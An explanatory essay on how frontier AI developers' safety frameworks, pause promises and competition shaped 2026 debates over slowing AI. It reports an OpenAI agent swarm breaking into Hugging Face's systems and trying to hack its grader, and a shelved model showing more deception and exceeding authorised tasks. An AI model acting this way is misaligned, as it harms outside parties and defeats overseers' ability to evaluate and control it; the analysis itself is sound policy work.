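OpenAI's framework is more elaborate. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. For some dangers, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. That is a firmer promise to stop than any Anthropic now makes about weapons, although OpenAI itself sets the standard for resuming development.

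On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

By then OpenAI was already replacing the framework. It announced a rewrite on August 18, after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, linked the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra to the growing risks of more capable systems. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI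 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than the 2025 text. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This would move the decision to well before release. However, OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

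### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

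There is a reasonable argument for an exception like this. A filter that blocks a terrorist will also block some legitimate biologists. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model still blocks those biologists but prevents much less harm.

These conditions are weaker than they seem. OpenAI can easily keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's if the rival has almost none, and OpenAI itself judges whether the added risk is small. Once OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, a third company with the same clause could compare itself with either OpenAI or the rival. The most careless developer's safeguards would then be the minimum for all the others, though no company would have to go below them.

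The argument also fits some risks better than others. An attacker who already has one AI assistant may gain little from a second. But if a rival lost control of its AI, that would not make it safer for OpenAI to lose control of its own. The exception still covers every risk OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

Google acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if developers across the industry adopt them, according to ConductAtlas. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google was more explicit and warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

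### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's original promise was much simpler. In September 2023, according to GovAI, it committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level of danger and it could not put adequate protections in place first. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 14, 2025) still summarised this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

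That promise already had an exception, in a footnote most readers would have missed. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception closely resembles OpenAI's clause of the previous month, and Anthropic had first included it in October 2024.

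On February 24, 2026, Anthropic moved this idea from a footnote to the centre of its policy. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

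Anthropic has replaced its general promise to pause with an appendix that sets out what it will do in particular competitive situations. Two of the appendix's three commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
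| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor is careless | No specific commitment |

The last row describes the situation that most people worry about, but it is not in Anthropic's list. The promise to delay when ahead resembles the 2013 race model, in which a company can take precautions without falling behind only to the extent that it has a lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which leaves it free to pause but does not commit it to doing so.

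These commitments are hard to trigger. Before either of the first two promises binds it, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close or "strong evidence" that all of them are careful, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Competitors keep their newest models secret for commercial reasons, so Anthropic will rarely be certain enough unless outside evaluators can compare several companies' internal systems.

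### A threshold under the new rules

Anthropic has since crossed its threshold for automated research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI capabilities are improving, or are likely to improve, at twice their previous rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

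Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive without progress speeding up nearly that much.

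Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026. Under the new wording, AI could dramatically speed up research without meeting the threshold, as long as other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate steady. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of recursive self-improvement, which should make progress accelerate. The explanation makes sense, but the change also removed one way of reaching the threshold while the company was getting close to it.

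In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

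On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a revised prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

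Counting expected progress makes the threshold more cautious, because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research behind them has already happened. It also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had kept METR from publishing its forecasts.

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. At this point, its plan calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats from employees or from AI itself. The plan also includes internal attacks on its filters and published progress reports with external review. Some of this work had already begun. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched the security research projects,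 and it met its goal for testing the weapons filters in October.

Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry at the same threshold. It says developers should be able to show that not even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could use their AI to cause a catastrophe, and should limit even their chief executives' ability to get around the rules. Anthropic has not promised to reach that standard before it continues.

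### Did competition weaken the promises?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI, but Anthropic's written commitments largely support their conclusion about that company.

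An Anthropic executive gave competition as part of the reason, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold then in force, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

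Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. People may have joined Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, partly because they thought the company would stop if it had to. Anthropic presented the promise to pause as the main point of the policy, so a footnote about careless rivals does not fully answer this complaint.

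The case against OpenAI is more mixed. Before April 2025, it promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Its new framework lets it release models with High capabilities. This is a smaller retreat than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. A very capable model could have qualified under either version if its protections were strong enough. The new framework also focuses much more on misaligned models inside the company, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But the same critique finds that OpenAI does not specify how certain it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

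The competitor clause is more clearly a loosening, because it gives OpenAI a new reason to require less and doesn't require it to do more when a rival is more careful. Anthropic's appendix at least works in both directions, since it can also oblige the company to match better practice elsewhere.

Anthropic defends the change by saying it has become more honest about what one company can achieve. A promise to stop even if others don't has little value if the company would abandon it under pressure, and it could mislead people who plan around it. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Changing the promise beforehand was more honest than quietly breaking it in a crisis, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

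The 2026 policy adds obligations that fit this defence. Anthropic must publish its assessment of the total danger, even if its own contribution is small. It must compare its safeguards with those of competitors when it uses their behaviour as a justification, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review and has had to approve the reviewer. These duties expose the company's reasoning to criticism much more reliably than the old promise to pause did.

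But the defence applies only to promises that become useless or harmful when rivals don't make them too. A company can let an independent body decide whether its safeguards are adequate, or publish in advance which test results would make it stop, without waiting for anyone else. Either step would limit its freedom and might slow it down. Anthropic says it avoids fixed tests because the science is immature. That is a reasonable argument for revising tests often, but a weaker one for publishing no stopping conditions at all. The argument for moving ahead because rivals are careless is weakest for dangers that rivals don't already create, such as a developer losing control of its own system.

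Companies that want to stop but can't do it alone should welcome rules that bind them all. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how to pass it. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. Neither company has yet given an outsider that power over its own models.

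Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, not on what competitors do. Amodei also described several new voluntary precautions that the company hopes to formalise over time. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

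## Who wants to slow down, who refuses, and why?

In 2026 the first calls to prepare for a slowdown came from inside the companies. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a slowdown to be possible if AI research began to move too fast for people to supervise, but they did not ask for one yet. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

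By early September Pachocki wanted slowdowns as well as tools. He wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on monitoring its models, or on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), to responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers had shared safety standards.

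Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time key colleagues who were staying at the company also said publicly that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Three days later Amodei published a plan for slowing down.

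### Amodei's plan

Amodei had previously called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and said that two developments had convinced him.

One was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thought companies should pursue this very carefully, "if at all". The other was the break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a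 network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The break-in is good evidence that agents can behave this badly, but the evidence for the timetable is weaker. Anthropic itself estimated in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and the figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's personal forecast.

His plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

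| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training | Each company, alone if necessary |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with government help on the legal obstacles |
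| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments | Governments |

On September 12, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outside evaluators watch, which doesn't slow anything down. It only proposed that everyone slow down. Amodei started with evaluators because they make promises to slow down verifiable. That order is sensible, since a company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

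ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

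Amodei came to support slowing down, though he had thought it made little sense in 2023. He explained that developers then had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

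This is a good argument for doing alignment research on today's models, but a weaker reason to dismiss the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories wanted to use the time to write shared safety protocols and arrange outside audits. Neither required a powerful model, and Amodei's plan now calls for both. The argument also doesn't make clear when to slow down. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone could always use the argument to justify building one more generation. It works only if developers can tell when they are getting close to the critical level. They may not be able to, since Anthropic had difficulty judging whether it had crossed its own automated research threshold.

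Amodei thinks people would lose less by waiting than they fear. At a Salesforce conference on September 15, he said that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of its possible value. If he is right, customers would still have plenty to gain from existing models during a slowdown. A developer that slowed down alone could still lose those customers to a rival with a better model. A joint slowdown by every leading developer would greatly reduce that risk, but an antitrust lawyer might object because customers would have nowhere better to go.

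### How far the other chief executives agreed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication.

| Who | Response on September 12 | New commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Evaluators with employee-like access |
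| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | None |

None of them said how much to slow down, when to start, or who would measure it. Musk didn't say which of Amodei's steps he supported. Hassabis left open the details, which determine whether anyone slows down at all.

Altman went furthest. His full reply, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. But he and Amodei seem to mean different things by pacing. Altman expected progress to be slower because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", ABC News reported. On this account, the slowdown is a side effect of safety work and would shrink if those costs fell. Amodei wants a limit on the rate of progress itself, regardless of those costs.

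OpenAI's policy staff had come closer to Amodei's position a few days earlier. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He did not commit OpenAI to any particular limit.

Microsoft's position was less clear. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said on September 18 that the industry should not build something it can't control, and that the industry's new concern for safety was responsible, not self-interested. He counted Zuckerberg among the leaders who had come to share this view, although Zuckerberg had distanced himself from a coordinated slowdown three days earlier. Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate either, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026).

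### Can the market keep AI safe?

Zuckerberg objects that companies don't need an agreement to be careful. He wrote on September 15 that nobody will want an agent that ignores its user's wishes, which gives developers "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. He added that companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In his argument, each company therefore has a reason to train its models at a safe pace and the ability to do so.

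His example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta held back for several months to make it safer. He wrote that Meta did so without first asking its rivals to do the same.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both worry about a race towards recursive self-improvement, and they disagree mainly about the remedy. Zuckerberg proposes that companies devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people. Anthropic would fail that test, since about four-fifths of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. But the test suits a company that earns its money from advertising to billions of users, and a company with a large enough computing budget could pass it and still spend billions on self-improving AI.

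Customers punish failures they can see. If an agent buys the wrong thing or leaks a password, its user will notice and may switch to another agent. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works best for products like Muse, although outsiders can't check how much of the delay was for safety.

The argument works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A criminal wants an agent that does exactly what it is told, so customer demand won't make a developer refuse dangerous requests. Hugging Face was not a customer for the OpenAI model that broke into its systems, and OpenAI had not released that model to anyone. Customers can also reward the wrong behaviour, because a model that cheats successfully on its tests may look better to them than an honest one. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

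Customer demand can keep AI safe only if customers know what happens before a model goes on sale. So even someone who shares Zuckerberg's faith in the market has a reason to support more disclosure and inspection.

Liability can protect people who are not customers, because a victim can sue without having bought anything. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also prefers liability to government approval of models. The European Union's strict product liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

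Liability is limited as a deterrent because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it can lose only its $1 trillion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the risk, although spending up to $100 billion could be worthwhile for society. Liability would still give a company as valuable as Anthropic good reason to guard against a botnet that did a few hundred billion dollars of damage, but too little reason to prevent a disaster costing many times its value.

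Product liability also mostly covers products that a company has put on the market, so it is poorly suited to accidents during training. Victims of such an accident would need another legal claim and would have to prove whose system caused the harm.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also trusts companies to handle safety themselves. At the same Salesforce conference as Amodei, Huang called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice". He said that a company that notices its product is unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

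Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train and run AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot. That is a reason to check Huang's argument carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong. Some safety work does help a company move faster. A developer that catches a fault early avoids an expensive repair, and customers will trust a reliable agent with more work. But OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, so at least some precautions involve a trade-off.

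Huang's rule also depends on the company noticing the problem in time. Relying on that is reasonable when a fault shows up in testing and does limited damage, but much less so when a system can do serious harm before anyone notices. A company that moves faster also has less time to look for problems.

Meta and Nvidia did accept some coordination two weeks later, when both signed the voluntary White House accord.

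### Why don't they just slow down?

Late on September 12, David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump who had been his "AI czar", dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". He later told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

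Anthropic had already explained why it would not pause alone. It argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on Amodei's essay that is also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Gan's model partly supports this argument, although in it a company that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat.

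Outsiders can therefore learn little about a company's motives from its response to Sacks's dare. A sincere company that fears losing its place would refuse to slow down alone, and so would a cynical company that only wanted rules to hold back its rivals. Outsiders can also learn little from a public call for coordination, because the leader in a race gains from a binding agreement whether it cares about safety or only about staying ahead.

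*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports that critics also warn the push would sideline American companies that favour more open models. Whether they are right depends on how the rule works. If every developer may improve its models only at a certain rate, the leader stays ahead. If the limit applies only to models above a certain capability level, other companies can catch up to that level, and the leader loses much of its advantage. Compulsory evaluators are a more obvious burden on small companies, which might struggle to host them, whereas Anthropic has already agreed to have them.

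Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. The technology investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Olson, also thought Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

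*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests a more cynical explanation, that the real reason for a slowdown could be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI and how fast they spend investors' money. A joint slowdown would let both companies spend less and earn money from their existing models for longer. But it would save Anthropic less than this theory implies, because most of the infrastructure deals in its prospectus can't be cancelled. Talk of a slowdown can also frighten investors. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the essay, when Anthropic was about to ask investors for a record sum.

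Other evidence counts against a purely commercial motive. The July letter came six weeks before Coxon resigned, and its signatories worked for several competing companies. Meta's chief scientist had nothing obvious to gain from protecting Anthropic's lead. This makes it unlikely that one company invented the alarm to hurt its rivals, though it doesn't establish what any particular chief executive wanted.

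A company would show its sincerity better by giving up money or freedom whether or not its rivals did the same. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators does this, though the sacrifice is modest. A company could also publish exactly how much it would slow down if named rivals did the same, and let outsiders verify the slowdown. It would lose little if the rivals refused, so it would have few excuses for not making such an offer. Altman, Musk and Hassabis offered nothing so specific in their replies to Amodei.

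Antitrust law, however, might make such an offer risky.

### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, even if its rivals then make the same choice for their own reasons. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

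Companies could probably defend an agreement to share a test for dangerous behaviour. An agreement to improve their products more slowly is much riskier legally, since competition is supposed to give customers better products sooner. Safety concerns may not justify it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was in effect arguing that competition itself was harmful.

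On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies agreed, largely in public and on a single day, to make progress more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs argue that this reduces the value of their subscriptions.

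The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement with one another. Praising the same essay may not be enough, particularly when nobody named a rate or a date. But courts can infer an agreement from what competitors say and then do, so the case against the four companies would become stronger if they kept their word and began to slow down together.

The suit is compatible with the view that AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object to the companies setting limits through such agreements, but not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

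The plaintiffs did not sue Meta or Microsoft. Constantin noted that Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing to coordinate are very similar to the plaintiffs' argument. A company's lawyers now have an obvious reason to advise saying nothing about a joint slowdown, even if its executives support one.

Amodei had expected some of this and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work on safety. Both are right, because OpenAI can monitor its agents, admit evaluators and delay its own models without consulting anyone, but it would take a legal risk if it agreed with Google on how quickly both companies will improve their models.

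Most of the antitrust specialists consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for the companies but saw value in government guidance. One suggested asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, or the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. The same contributor warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance and thought the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public. These were anonymous opinions from a selected panel, so they are better evidence of the available arguments than of what the profession believes.

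*Washington Monthly* was harsher, calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in its introduction to *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026). A request to discuss safety tests is easier to defend than that suggests, because even a company acting in good faith might worry about being sued. But the legal risk doesn't explain why a company would fail to do things that require no agreement with its rivals. And if Congress set the speed limit, each company could obey it without making a deal with the others.

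### Leaving the companies, or stopping them

Some people think Amodei and Altman have conceded far too little. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addressed the companies' staff on October 8 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). A week earlier, he had briefed the United Nations Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches that he found very similar to his own. Altman told the council that "we have a choice in front of us", but Bengio complained that the leading companies' chief executives don't act as if they believe they have one.

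Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China. He also rejects each company's belief that it must get there before its American rivals because only it will use the technology morally. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build such systems safely, and he does not expect enough regulation in time. He therefore asks researchers who put safety first to leave the companies.

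He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. Whether leaving helps also depends on what the researcher worked on and who replaces them. If someone less careful replaces a careful researcher, the company may move just as fast and take fewer precautions. If the researcher's work mainly helped the company release its next model, leaving could slow it down. The effect is probably greatest when people are hard to replace, or when many leave together.

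Coxon's departure suggests that one resignation can draw attention to AI risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it came just before a surge of public attention, which the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased. But Coxon had authority partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and the twentieth such resignation would attract less attention than the first. Staff who stay can also put pressure on a company by threatening to leave.

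Bengio has a stake in the decision too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people, and he invites departing researchers to join it or organisations like it. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. That is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year, although LawZero plans to raise billions more. Researchers who move there would escape the commercial pressure but would currently have far less computing power.

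Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. His argument applies even to careful companies and is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view that each company already has enough reason to be safe.

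Others want the government to stop the most advanced work altogether. Berkowitz noted that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A halt could make sense for someone who doubts that an extra year or two of research will be enough, because pacing prevents disaster only if safety research can catch up in the added time. A ban on training above a certain size would also be easier to define than the difference between "extremely fast" and "only somewhat fast".

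Bengio's principle that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" would justify a halt, but stopping also carries risks, so the principle is too strict to settle the question alone. Amodei objects that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, including cures for diseases, or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. The danger of authoritarian control also limits his own plan, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China allows.

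## Do developers actually hold models back?

At least two developers do. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused some training, slowed one release and cancelled another, while Anthropic delayed releases and postponed a training run. Both companies did this voluntarily, whereas in June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. Most of the delays lasted weeks, and most didn't stop the company's researchers from working on better models.

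### OpenAI and the Astra models

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work, but delayed some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for them. It restarted a large run on August 28.

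OpenAI also slowed Astra's release. On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, so it would test more and pause internal activities that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities. The announcements came four weeks apart, but the real delay could be shorter or longer, depending on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

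OpenAI's rivals went ahead with their own releases. Fortune (2026) reported that on August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its existing precautions were adequate and that it therefore had no reason to hold back. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models at the start of September, while Astra was still unreleased.

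OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November. Anthropic had already released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

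OpenAI cancelled a planned launch while a competitor kept releasing models, which is fairly strong evidence that its tests can change its decisions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a model its customers wanted. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so Zuckerberg's argument about market incentives would also explain the decision. Shelving the release also did not stop development, since OpenAI was selling a successor about seven weeks after the news.

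### Mythos and Muse

Anthropic's best-known restriction came earlier in 2026, when it warned that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for the public and gave it to selected partners. According to The Blaze, they included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Many of them make or protect software that other organisations depend on, so they could use the model to look for flaws before attackers had anything as good. That head start lasts only until another developer catches up, and OpenAI had Astra ready by the beginning of September.

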